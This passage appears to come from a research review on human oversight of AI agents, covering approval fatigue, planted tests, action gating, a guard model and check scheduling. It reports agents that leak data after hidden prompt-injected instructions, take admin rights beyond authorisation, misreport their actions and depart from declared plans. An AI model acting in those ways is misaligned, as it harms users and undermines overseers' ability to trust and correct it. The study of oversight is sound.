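Mitchell and colleagues combine these effects into a broader claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that supervising a capable agent weakens the sustained attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the task that good oversight requires.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may train or evaluate agents on how often users approve their work. If a tired user approves a fluent plan without reading it and the developer counts this as a success, training will favour plans that are easy to approve, and users may then examine those plans even less. This could happen without anyone intending it. They offer this as a hypothesis and do not show that any agent has changed in this way.

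One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine's user evaluates a page, while an agent's user is asked to authorise steps in a plan that is already running. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but point out that people still need the attention to read them.

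Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody has demonstrated agents aligned well enough to make oversight unnecessary, though some people expect such agents. They add that training on user preferences could make matters worse, because people tend to prefer confident and agreeable output even when it makes them less sceptical.

The evidence is stronger for a short-term loss of attention than for a lasting loss of skill. Anthropic's experiment supports the loss of attention, subject to the doubt about who reached the later prompts. For the loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on users' own accounts and on research in other settings, such as an observational study of doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies. These studies did not follow people who supervise agents for months and measure whether they catch fewer bad actions.

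The slogan is also misleading because the loss of skill comes largely from delegation, not oversight. A developer who let an agent run with no supervision would lose just as much practice at coding. Removing approval prompts might therefore spare people tedium, but it would not preserve the skills they need when something goes wrong.

### Showing effects instead of commands

The most direct remedy is to give the person something they can judge. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send it to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine. To see the problem, the user has to know what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

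Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the prompt with 20 people each. Everyone judged six good and six bad requests.

| What the prompt showed | Bad requests caught | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
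| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the combined effect may have reduced unsafe approvals further, but after adjustment the plausible range runs from about 20 points fewer to about 4 points more. The statement did not help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 bad requests with or without it.

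Better prompts take longer to read, and at $90 an hour, the extra 17 seconds between the first and last versions cost about $0.42 per prompt. People also refused about 6 percentage points more of the good requests, which costs another $0.29 per prompt if each good action is worth $5. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, the higher catch rate makes up for both costs when the avoidable loss from a harmful action exceeds about $2,300. This estimate uses catch rates from a test in which half the requests were bad, so the real threshold is probably higher. Fuller prompts are therefore easier to justify for deleting shared data than for editing a file.

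The software also has to work out the effect correctly. In a separate test, the monitor behind the last version detected 89% of violations. When it misses one, the reviewer may see a reassuring statement about a harmful action.

Zhong and colleagues avoid some of this guesswork by letting the command run first. Their system, YoloFS, holds back an agent's file changes until the user accepts them, so the user can review which files changed instead of interpreting a command. It still asks for approval before sensitive reads, because nobody can undo a password leak.

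The system was tested on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that deleted documentation. After seeing a list of the changed files, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it accepted the changes, but the user could still have rejected them. On 112 routine tasks, the system also reduced user interventions from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. A program played the user in these tests, so they do not show whether a person would have caught the three remaining problems.

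People may approve actions more carefully when they have something concrete to inspect. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who read diffs (the lines that a change adds and removes) were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action without close review. However, these developers may simply be more careful people.

### Friction, rotation and planted tests

Mitchell and colleagues suggest making some approvals deliberately harder, for example by having reviewers record a view before seeing the agent's recommendation or answer the question "what assumption does this approval rest on?" Earlier research found that steps like these can reduce overreliance on AI advice, although people may like systems that use them less. That research did not involve approving agents' actions. If every prompt came with a question, reviewers would probably click through it without thinking, so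 these steps make more sense for a few serious decisions.

Breaks and rotation can reduce tiredness, but Anthropic's results suggest a limit to how much they help. Even testers who met the dangerous command early had a catch rate of only about 17%, so fully resting a tired reviewer might raise the rate from 5% to 17%, and most dangerous commands would still get through. A replacement reviewer also has to learn what the agent is working on, and a developer working alone has nobody to hand over to.

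Planted tests measure whether people are paying attention. In airport screening, software adds fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices them. Mitchell and colleagues propose similarly planting known errors in agents' output. A reviewer who missed one would take a break, hand over to someone else or be retrained. Anthropic's experiment was in effect a planted test, and an organisation could test its own staff the same way, as long as the planted command never runs.

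Such tests would measure a team's catch rate more precisely than any one person's. If someone catches 14% of 50 planted commands, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. With one planted command for every 50 real prompts, that person would have to review 2,500 real prompts to see all 50.

Planted tests might also improve attention, since they make bad commands less rare and let people learn from their misses. Anthropic's experiment did not examine this, because each tester saw only one planted command. The tests also use up some attention, and staff may learn to recognise them. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that the tests are a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to judge performance. Even so, a team whose reviewers keep missing planted commands would learn, before a real bad command gets through, that its approval gate offers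 little protection.

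## Which actions should wait for a person

Every approval prompt uses attention that the reviewer may need for a later one, so designers have to choose which actions require approval. Many schemes start with whether an action can be reversed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that build, defend and test software, treats reversibility as the most important criterion because it "converts an error into a cost", such as the minute it takes to restore a file. Reversibility is a sensible first criterion, but it gives the wrong answer often enough that designers need others too.

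### What each criterion tracks

A gate is worth more when an action is more likely to be harmful (q) or when the avoidable loss is larger (L). Each of the usual criteria is a rough guide to either q or L.

| Criterion | What it helps to estimate | Where it misleads on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | How much of the loss the user could undo (L) | Removing a public link to a salary file takes a second, but anyone who opened it may have a copy |
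| Possible damage | How bad the worst outcome would be (L) | A nightly job that rebuilds a database could destroy it, but may have worked every night for a year |
| Effects on other people | Losses that the user does not bear and may not notice (L) | Accepting a meeting invitation affects a colleague but rarely matters |
| Cost | The money at stake (L) | Ten refunds of $900 all stay under a $1,000 limit |
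| Sensitivity of data | The harm if information reaches the wrong person (L) | An agent can delete an irreplaceable public dataset without touching a secret |
| Novelty | How little anyone knows about the chance of a mistake (q) | Reading an unfamiliar public web page is new but usually harmless |
| Authorisation | Whether the user wanted this particular action (q) | A user can explicitly tell the agent to wipe the wrong database |

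The salary file shows why asking whether an action can be undone is too simple a test. In *From Interaction to Impact*, Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024) classified the effects of actions in phone apps. They began with three levels of reversibility: instant, possible in several steps, and impossible without outside help. Workshops with twelve specialists persuaded them that these levels were not enough. Some apps let people retract a message only within a couple of minutes. A customer can easily cancel an order until it ships, but afterwards has to return the goods. Even a successful reversal may leave a notification or an edit history behind. The workshops also led to a separate category for effects on other people, who cannot "unsee" what the agent has shown them.

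Even trained annotators found it hard to label how reversible an action was. Two of them chose the same category only 55.5% of the time, but they agreed 95% of the time on an action's overall impact, which the instructions defined by how much say the user would want in it. Some of the gap is expected because reversibility had five options and impact had three. Still, people may find it easier to tell whether they would want to be asked about an action than to work out how to undo it.

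Reading data is another awkward case. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades twelve classes of action by reversibility and consequence. Drafting a document is fully reversible, merging code is semi-reversible and notifying a customer is hard to reverse. Reading ranks lowest because it has no side effects. Reading leaves the database unchanged, but people may still object to an agent reading their bank transactions, which Yan's experiment counted as overreach. Anything the agent has read can also end up in a later message.

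Some small edits matter because they change the controls on the agent. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform where coding agents help researchers run scientific workflows. The agents can edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking, but writing anywhere else in the home directory always requires approval, because such a write could change the agent's own permissions. The user could reverse a change to those permissions in seconds, but by then the agent might have taken many actions that would otherwise have waited for approval.

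Authorisation is separate from harm, and Anthropic graded the two on different scales when it reviewed flagged Claude Code sessions. In one incident at the company, someone asked the agent to set up read-only billing access, and it chose a role with full administrative control. Nobody had authorised that role, even if no one would ever have misused it. An authorised action can still be harmful, as when a user explicitly asks the agent to delete rows from a production database. A confirmation prompt that only repeats the request adds little, but one that shows how many rows will be deleted might change the user's mind.

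Sometimes an action should ideally wait for a person's approval, but there is no time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If an agent has one second to block a suspicious card payment, the bank must either let it act without individual approval or not use it for that job.

A low score on one criterion should not cancel a high score on another. The link to the salary file is inexpensive, familiar and easy to remove, but the data is sensitive enough to justify a gate. However, gating every action that looks risky on any criterion would hold up most outgoing email, so someone still has to compare the likely harm with the disruption caused by a pause.

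### Tools, consequences and individual actions

The simplest gate requires a person's approval for every use of a category of tool, such as every shell command or every file write. It is predictable and easy to build because the harness only has to check which tool the agent has requested. However, a single tool can do very different things.

*Safety Sentry* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes to a scratch file and an agent that runs `rm -rf` on `/home`, which would delete every user's files. A rule that blocks all file changes stops both, because it checks only the kind of operation, not which files it affects or whether anyone needs them. The user then gets a prompt for each, which adds to approval fatigue. Wang and colleagues note that asking a coding agent to refactor a login module can produce dozens of prompts.

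Broad permissions can let harmful actions run without a person's approval. Some Claude Code users have standing rules that let any Python command run. A Python script can delete files or send data elsewhere, so Anthropic considers these rules practically equivalent to allowing every shell command.

A second approach groups actions by consequence. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions run on their own, medium-risk actions run while an operator is kept informed, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. This would allow the scratch-file write and hold the mass deletion for approval, provided someone has sorted the actions correctly in advance. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) notes that categories that are too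 coarse block safe actions, while categories that are too fine become a burden to maintain.

The same command can also belong in different categories depending on the situation. Anthropic explains that `git push`, which uploads code to a repository, is routine if the repository is the team's private one but may be a leak if it is public. `git reset --hard` discards uncommitted changes, so its risk depends on whether there are any. Wang and colleagues make the same point about an instruction to delete all `.tmp` files in a project, which is safe or unsafe depending on how that project uses them.

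A gate that evaluates each action can take these facts into account. The table shows how the three approaches would typically treat four actions.

| Proposed action | Gate by tool | Gate by consequence | Gate by individual action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write to a scratch file | Ask | Run | Run |
| Delete everything in `/home` | Ask | Ask | Ask or refuse |
| Push code to the team's private repository | Ask | Ask, if all pushes share a tier | Run |
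| Push the same code to a public repository | Ask | Ask, if all pushes share a tier | Ask or refuse |

The third approach produces the fewest pointless questions, but something has to make the judgement, and users can't easily predict it. A rule based on location, like the one in *PegasusAI Studio*, is a reasonable compromise. It distinguishes between two uses of the same tool, and one sentence is enough to explain it to a user.

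### How Safety Sentry decides

Chen and colleagues trained a small language model, Safety Sentry, to review each action an agent proposes before the action runs. The model receives the user's task, the type of application, the agent's earlier steps and their results, the proposed action and, where available, notes on the user's preferences.

The guard chooses between three outcomes. *Execute* lets the action run. *Ask* sends the user a question, for instance when the request leaves out an amount or matches two files with the same name. *Refuse* blocks actions that the designers consider unacceptable whatever the user wants, such as stealing credentials or destroying audit records. A guard that only labels actions safe or unsafe has to treat an unclear request the same way as an attempted theft.

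The model writes out some brief reasoning and then assigns a probability to each outcome: p_E for execute, p_A for ask and p_R for refuse. If p_R is at least as high as both of the others, the action is refused. Otherwise, the software sets p_R aside and calculates

q_E = p_E / (p_E + p_A)

It executes the action if q_E is at least as high as a threshold, τ, and asks if it is lower.

Suppose p_E = 0.5, p_A = 0.4 and p_R = 0.1. Refusal is not the most likely outcome, so the software calculates q_E = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4), or about 0.56. The action runs if τ is 0.5, but the software asks the user if τ is 0.7. An operator can therefore make the model more or less cautious by changing τ, without retraining it. Chen and colleagues found that the best balance of errors came at τ = 0.38 for a ticketing service and 0.78 for a password manager.

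The formula can let an action run even when the model assigns a substantial probability to refusing it. If p_E = 0.48, p_A = 0.10 and p_R = 0.42, then q_E is about 0.83, and the action runs even at τ = 0.8. The 42% probability of refusal has no effect because execution was slightly more likely. Chen and colleagues do not report how often such cases arise. A more cautious rule would require asking the user whenever p_R was substantial.

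The model can use notes on users' preferences to treat the same action differently for different users. In one pair of tests, an agent proposed a public link to a customer document, with no password or expiry date. One user's notes required both, so the model asked the user first. The other user's notes had approved a link to that document without a password, so the model let the agent create the link. A gate based on the tool or the usual consequence would have treated the two requests alike. However, in a test of 100 examples, accuracy fell from 87% to 81% when Chen and colleagues added contradictory or outdated notes.

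### How far to trust the results

To create training data, Chen and colleagues had an agent carry out tasks on real software, including accounting, chat and medical records systems filled with invented data. Two language models then labelled each step as "execute", "ask" or "refuse", using a list of 14 patterns. The researchers settled disagreements between the models and checked the entire test set, where they report 92% human agreement. They added relabelled examples from five existing benchmarks, which brought the total to 9,203, and trained on 7,767 of them.

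The paper reports two error rates. The over-ask rate is the share of actions labelled "execute" for which the model asked anyway. The under-ask rate is the share of actions labelled "ask" that the model allowed to run without asking. Raising τ increases the over-ask rate and reduces the under-ask rate.

| Model | Accuracy | Over-ask rate | Under-ask rate | Share of "refuse" actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
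| Safety Sentry | 91.0% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7% | 13.5% | 14.8% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.8% | 8.3% | 27.5% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.6% | 3.7% | 57.8% | 61.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B (Safety Sentry before training) | 52.0% | 23.0% | 47.0% | 56.1% |

DeepSeek-V3's results show why both rates matter. It rarely asked the user unnecessary questions, but it failed to ask about more than half of the actions that called for a question.

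The comparison gives Safety Sentry an advantage because it was trained on thousands of examples labelled by the same rules as the test. The larger models, which now have newer successors, got only a short summary of those rules. The 18-point lead over Claude Opus 4.7 therefore mostly shows that training can teach a small model to apply a particular policy. That is useful to a company with its own policy, but it doesn't show that the small model is a better judge of what users want. The tasks and preferences were largely synthetic, and nobody asked users what they wanted. Also, if both labelling models made the same mistake on a training example, no disagreement would have revealed it.

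A fairer comparison uses an email service that Chen and colleagues left out of the training data. Safety Sentry was right on 85.4% of the actions in that service and Claude Opus 4.7 on 80.8%, a difference of about nine actions out of 198. Safety Sentry's over-ask rate rose to 16.5%, so it would ask noticeably more needless questions on an unfamiliar service. In another test, with four combinations of agent software and underlying model, the under-ask rate ranged from 5.5% to 14.7%, so the 5% in the table is probably optimistic for a new deployment.

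Adjusting the threshold does little to catch confident mistakes. In one example, an agent proposed to invite someone to a legal team's account as an administrator because the person had passed on a colleague's approval. The label was "ask", but Safety Sentry gave execution a probability of 0.89 and asking only 0.07. That makes q_E about 0.92, so the operator would need an even higher threshold to catch the mistake, which would lead to many more questions about harmless actions.

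The test set also had a far higher share of problematic actions than ordinary work does, with only 38% of all its actions labelled "execute". Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 actions deserve a question. At the error rates in the table, Safety Sentry would ask about 50 needless questions and at most 19 useful ones. That is far better than asking about all 1,000 actions, but nearly three-quarters of the questions would be unnecessary.

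### Moving the judgement up to the plan

The user could make one larger decision at the start, by reviewing the agent's plan, instead of many small ones along the way. Mozannar and colleagues argue that this review takes effort early but can save more later, because a misunderstanding is easier to fix before the agent has spent an hour on it. The user may also know something the agent doesn't. If the user asks for a laptop charger and the agent plans to search Amazon, the user can point out that only the manufacturer's site sells the official one. An approval prompt at the checkout would come too late to prevent the wasted search.

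The rejection rates that Anthropic reports for Claude Code, 39% for plans and 3% for individual permission requests, seem to support this.

But users can reject things that aren't dangerous, so the 39% and 3% rejection rates don't measure how often they caught something harmful. A developer might reject a plan because it uses the wrong library, does too much at once or solves the problem in an ugly way. To compare how well the two kinds of review prevent harm, Anthropic would have to report how many plans and requests were harmful and what share of the harmful ones users rejected.

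There are also many more requests than plans. If a task involves one plan and 13 permission requests, users would on average reject as many requests as plans, since 13 × 3% is 39%. With dozens of requests, most rejections would be of individual actions. The low rate per request therefore doesn't mean that the gates have no effect.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gives more direct evidence about plan review, and its results are not very encouraging. In its experiment, 248 people used a simulated assistant for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking travel. Some people could edit the assistant's plan, some could correct each step as it ran, and others could do both or neither. The original plans for the three high-risk tasks were all imperfect, but most people trusted them. One plan combined two actions in a single step, which made the assistant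 miss a transaction. Nobody got the right result on that task without editing the plan, and only 10% to 13% of those who could edit it got the right result.

Editing could also make a good plan worse. In one low-risk task, the assistant succeeded 95% of the time when it followed its original plan automatically, but only 75% of the time when people could change the plan first. Asking people to review everything can therefore lower the success rate as well as take time.

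In another task in the experiment, the plan was correct, but the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Only 6% of people got the right result when the plan ran automatically, compared with 23% of those who could correct individual steps. Most people in the second group still missed the problem, but they couldn't have found it by reviewing the plan alone because the error arose during execution.

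Agents may also depart from the plan. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested three open-weight models on browsing, coding and simulated household tasks. The agents carried out all the steps they had declared, in order, in 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. They completed long plans least often. On one set of browsing tasks, DeepSeek-V4 kept to 73% of its shortest plans but only 6% of those with more than ten steps. A single missed step counted as a failure, but extra actions between steps did not, so an agent that followed the plan perfectly and also deleted a colleague's branch would pass.

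Departing from a plan sometimes helps an agent. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs in which coding agents tried to fix software bugs, most of them with a plan in their instructions. The standard plan told the agent to reproduce the bug before fixing it. Agents that skipped this step sometimes solved problems where they had otherwise got stuck trying to satisfy a faulty test they had written. Overall, though, agents fixed more bugs with the standard plan than without a plan, and repeating the plan every five steps improved results further. Reminders make an agent more likely to follow a plan but cannot guarantee it, because the plan is only text in the model's input.

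Plan review works as a control only if the harness enforces what the user approved. If the developer in the branch example accepts a plan to delete only local branches, the harness can block every deletion on the server without asking again. The plan can't name the branches to delete, because the agent doesn't know which local ones look stale until it has listed them. If some of those contain work that exists nowhere else, it is worth having the agent stop again to show the developer the list before it deletes anything.

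## How often to check during a long task

Rules that block risky actions do little to catch mistakes that look harmless when they happen. For example, if an agent planning a trip picks July 9 as the start date instead of July 4, every hotel and taxi it books afterwards will be wrong too. Someone has to check the work from time to time, because checking every step wastes that person's time and checking only at the end lets an early mistake affect everything after it.

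### A square-root rule

Suppose a check takes a person c seconds and each step has a chance q of going wrong. Each step the agent has completed since a mistake takes r seconds to find and redo. If the person checks every k steps, checking costs c/k per step. A stretch of k steps contains a mistake with a probability of about q·k. On average the mistake falls halfway through, so about k/2 steps need redoing. That adds q·k·r·k/2 per stretch, or q·r·k/2 per step. The total cost per step is about

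c/k + q·r·k/2

Longer intervals reduce the cost of checking and raise the cost of redoing work. The total is lowest where the two costs are equal, at

k = √(2c / (q·r))

If a check takes 30 seconds, the agent makes one mistake in 200 steps (q = 0.005), and each step takes 10 seconds to redo, the best interval between checks is about 35 steps. Checks and repairs then take 1.7 seconds per step, compared with 30 seconds if the person checks every step. The interval doesn't need to be exact, because checking half or twice as often adds only about 25% to that time.

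The rule holds only while q·k is small. Here it is 0.17, so roughly one stretch in six contains a mistake. If one step in ten went wrong, the formula would give an interval of about 8 steps and an 80% chance of a mistake in each stretch, but the actual chance would be 57%.

It also assumes that a check takes 30 seconds whether it covers 5 steps or 50. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the time a check takes grows in proportion to the number of steps, checking after every step is most efficient. A reviewer who reads every line saves no reading time by checking less often.

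### Older versions of the problem

Computer operators have long faced the same choice in deciding how often to save a job's state, so that it can restart from the last save, or checkpoint, after a crash. In *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974), Young showed that the best interval is roughly the square root of twice the saving time multiplied by the average time between failures. On one installation, saving took 15 seconds and a job failed about every 14.7 hours, so the best interval was 21 minutes. Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, in *A survey on checkpointing strategies*, note that many programs can only save at certain points, but that this reduces efficiency only slightly. In their example, a program that saves about 20 minutes early, on an interval of roughly two hours, keeps 99% of the best possible efficiency. An agent could likewise wait for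 a natural break in its work before asking for a check.

Unlike a crash, which an operator notices at once, an agent's mistake stays hidden until someone checks. Zhao and colleagues analyse a version in which a check shows only that a mistake has occurred since the last check, and the agent redoes all the work since then. This doubles the average amount of work lost compared with a crash, so the 2 drops out of the formula and the best interval in the example falls from 35 steps to about 24.

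They tested their formula on GPT-6 Astra, which worked through chains of 16 arithmetic steps and got 4.9% of steps wrong. When a check took as much work as 1, 4 or 16 steps, the formula predicted that checking every 4, 8 or 16 steps, respectively, would take the least total work of the intervals they tried, and the measurements agreed. A program did the checking and never missed a mistake, so the test supports the formula's math but not its use with human reviewers.

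Factories also have to decide how often to check. *Estimation of Process Parameters to Determine the Optimum Diagnosis Interval* (Dasgupta and Mandal, 2008) describes a method in which an inspector examines one in every m items and has the machine adjusted after finding a defect. The inspector may also work back through earlier items to find where the fault began.

### How people check an agent's work

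Zhou and colleagues found that people search an agent's work in much the same way, except that they usually start from the beginning. They watched eight people supervise three commercial agents on five tasks: planning a trip, filling a grocery cart, turning invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image and playing the cooking game Overcooked. Participants checked every step of the first task and only the final result of the other four.

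Participants tended to follow a cycle of confirming, diagnosing, correcting and redoing. They compared the final screen with what they had asked for. If it looked wrong, they went through the agent's steps in order until they found the first bad one, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the work from there. All 40 trials included a confirmation, 35 went on to diagnosis and 33 to correction.

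Seven of the eight people disliked checking only at the end. Six said that even with a pause button, they didn't know when to look. The agent's most common mistake was reporting something different from what it had done. For example, its log listed a click on July 4 but the screenshot showed July 9, so a person reading only the log would have missed the error.

### Scheduling checks one step at a time

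The square-root rule treats every step alike, but Zhou and colleagues built a model that can place more checks where mistakes are more likely. In their model, each step has its own chance of success, and once one step goes wrong, all later work counts as wrong until someone fixes the mistake.

Suppose the person has confirmed everything up to step i and will next check after step j. If the times are the same for every step, the expected time still needed is

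T[i, j] = C + P·V[j] + Σ F(m)·(D·(m − i) + X + R·(j − m + 1) + V[m − 1])

The person always spends C confirming the result. With probability P, steps i + 1 to j are all right, and the task continues from step j. V[j] is the expected time from there if every later check comes at the best moment. F(m) is the probability that the first mistake is at step m, and the sum covers every step from i + 1 to j. If the first mistake is at step m, the person spends D on each step they inspect and X explaining the fix, and the agent takes R to redo each step from m to j. The redone steps could fail again, so the calculation resumes from step m − 1, the last one known to be right.

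A method called dynamic programming solves this by working backwards from the last step, which is always followed by a check. For each earlier step, the software finds the best place for the next check, using the answers it has already found for later steps.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with five steps whose chances of success are 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. They leave out X because the expected number of corrections is the same under any schedule.

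If the person has confirmed step 4, only step 5 remains. Confirming it takes 1 unit. With probability 0.15 it is wrong, which adds 2 units for inspecting and redoing it and returns the person to the same position. So V[4] = 1 + 0.15·(2 + V[4]), which gives about 1.5. Working back from there produces this schedule:

| Last step confirmed | Best time for the next check | Expected time remaining |
|---|---|---|
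| 4 | After step 5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | After step 5 | 2.4 |
| 2 | After step 5 | 3.2 |
| 1 | After step 3 | 5.5 |
| None | After step 2 | 7.5 |

If nothing goes wrong, the person checks after steps 2 and 5. The early check makes sense because there is already a 51% chance of a mistake by the end of step 2. The schedule takes 7.5 units on average, compared with 9.0 for checking every step and 9.7 for checking only at the end.

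A close precursor to this method is Toueg and Babaoğlu's *On the Optimum Checkpoint Selection Problem*, which showed in the early 1980s how to choose where to save a computer job made up of tasks with different failure rates. In their model, the computer reruns everything since the last save after a failure, whereas in the newer model the user finds the first bad step and keeps the work before it.

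### The experiment

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people from a university supervise a simulated agent, so that the researchers could control its speed and mistakes. Each person supervised a shopping task of 8 steps, an image-editing task of 12 and an Overcooked task of 16, once with checks scheduled by the model and once with a single check at the end. The two versions of each task had a mistake at the same point but different content, such as office supplies in one and fitness equipment in the other. A seventh trial contained no mistake, so that people would not always expect one.

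Scheduled checks cut the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, or 13.54%. The reduction was 17% for shopping, 16% for Overcooked and 7% for image editing. People spent more time confirming but less time diagnosing, and the agent redid less work. Each confirmation was 38% shorter on average because it covered fewer steps. Checks therefore took longer when the interval between them was longer, whereas the simplest version of the square-root rule assumes that every check takes the same time.

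Afterwards, 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred the scheduled checks, and 77% disagreed that the checks had disrupted them. But they had nothing else to do while they waited, and people who had to interrupt other work might like the checks less.

Scheduled checks saved time almost entirely when the agent went wrong early. They cut the time taken by about 29% for mistakes near the start and about 2% for mistakes in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% for mistakes near the end.

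The average saving would probably be smaller in a realistic mix of runs, because every run in the comparison contained a mistake. At the success rates Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of runs would have no mistakes, and extra checks only slow those runs down. But some real runs would contain several mistakes, which could make early checks more valuable.

The experiment also did not compare the schedule with simpler ones, such as a check every four steps. However, Zhou and colleagues simulated random checks at various frequencies. The best frequency did almost as well as their schedule, which used the same number of checks. When steps are about equally reliable, the number of checks seems to matter more than their exact placement.

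### When the person misses mistakes

The model assumes that a person who looks at a mistake always recognises it, but in the study that inspired it, people failed to identify a mistake in 5 of the 40 trials. In two, they couldn't tell whether a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport counted as wrong. In the other three, they saw that the game had gone badly but missed where the trouble started, partly because they expected the agent to correct itself.

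A lower catch rate can shorten or lengthen the best interval, depending on whether a missed mistake can still be caught at a later check. In Dasgupta and Mandal's factory example, a machine goes wrong at item 17, but only some of the items it makes after that are defective. The inspector examines item 20, which is fine, and finds the fault at item 30. If an agent's mistake stays visible in the same way, a person with catch rate d needs 1/d checks on average to find it, and the work to be redone grows until then. The best interval becomes √(c / (q·r·(1/d − ½))), which is shorter than it would be if every check caught the mistake.

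People may instead treat everything they have approved as finished, as in the model. Then they never find the mistakes they missed, and each check prevents less wasted work, so the best interval is longer, at √(2c / (d·q·r)). The table applies both formulas to the earlier example, using catch rates close to those that Yan and Anthropic measured for harmful or unauthorised actions. Catch rates for ordinary mistakes could be quite different.

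| Catch rate | Best interval if later checks can find the mistake | Best interval if approval is final | Mistakes never found if approval is final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 35 steps | 35 steps | 0% |
| 60% | 23 steps | 45 steps | 40% |
| 14% | 10 steps | 93 steps | 86% |

Neither interval is attractive at 14%. Checking every 10 steps more than triples the number of prompts, which would probably tire the reviewer and lower the catch rate again. Checking every 93 steps saves time but lets most mistakes through. A team in this position would do better to improve the checks, for instance by showing the reviewer test results, than to change how often they happen.

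Repeating a weak check is an inefficient way to catch mistakes. Zhao and colleagues give a formula for several independent checks of the same step. By this formula, if each check misses 86% of wrong steps and never rejects a good one, it takes 16 checks to cut the share of mistakes by a factor of ten. The same tired person checking 16 times would do worse, because the checks would not be independent.

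A check can also come too early to find a mistake. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, found that when computer faults take a long time to detect, the best checkpoint interval is at least as long as that delay. Something similar probably applies to a coding agent whose mistakes show up only when it runs the tests. A person who checks its work before then may approve a mistake.

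### Steps that nobody can redo

Zhou and colleagues' schedule minimises time on the assumption that the agent can fix every mistake by repeating steps. Suppose step 4 of their five-step example sends an email to a customer. The schedule has no check between steps 2 and 5 in most runs, so there is about a 7% chance that the agent sends the email based on a mistake in step 3. A check after step 5 would find the mistake only after the email had reached the customer.

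Requiring a check after step 3 changes the best schedule to checks after steps 1, 3 and 5, and raises the expected total from 7.5 units to 7.8. The extra 0.3 is worthwhile if an email based on an error does more than about four units of harm, equivalent to roughly the time it takes to redo four steps. Most such emails to customers would do more harm than that.

This check still can't catch a mistake in step 4 itself, such as a wrong recipient. Catching that requires an approval gate on the finished message, which scheduled checks can't replace. As future work, Zhou and colleagues propose mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent appears.

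Some damage builds up gradually. For example, an agent working from the wrong mailing list might send one bad message at each step. If every step after a mistake did harm equivalent to 90 seconds of the user's time, r would rise from 10 to 100 seconds and the best interval would fall from 35 steps to 11.

Leaving harm out of the calculation matters most when the user is away. If an agent redoes its own work overnight, a sleeping user loses almost no time, so r is small, while waking the user for a check is disruptive. A schedule based only on the user's time would then have almost no checks, even if the agent had access to the company's bank account.

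### More reliable agents

As agents improve, the best interval between checks grows more slowly than their error rate falls, because q is under the square root. The table again assumes that each check takes 30 seconds and redoing a step takes 10 seconds.

| Chance of a mistake per step | Best interval | Mistakes in 10,000 steps | Checks in 10,000 steps | Checks with a mistake to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
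| 1 in 200 | 35 steps | 50 | 289 | 1 in 6 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 110 steps | 5 | 91 | 1 in 19 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 346 steps | 0.5 | 29 | 1 in 58 |

An agent that makes a hundredth as many mistakes still needs a tenth as many checks. People miss a larger share of mistakes when mistakes are rare, so the assumption that the person checking always recognises one becomes less realistic as the agent improves.

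A short task can need no intermediate checks if the agent rarely makes mistakes. Zhou and colleagues varied the success rate in a 16-step image-editing task. At 70% or below, their model put a check after nearly every step. The number of checks fell quickly above 80%, and at 99% only the final check remained. They suggest that when mistakes are rare, the main purpose of checking is to keep the user's trust in line with the agent's reliability.

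All of these schedules require an estimate of q. It could come from the agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the agent completes half the time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of human work, so the horizon works like a radioactive half-life. Suppose the half-life is 10 hours, a check takes 5 minutes, and finding and redoing faulty work takes 10 minutes for each hour's worth done since the mistake. The square-root rule then gives a check after every 3.8 hours' worth of work, or every 5.4 hours' worth if the half-life doubles.

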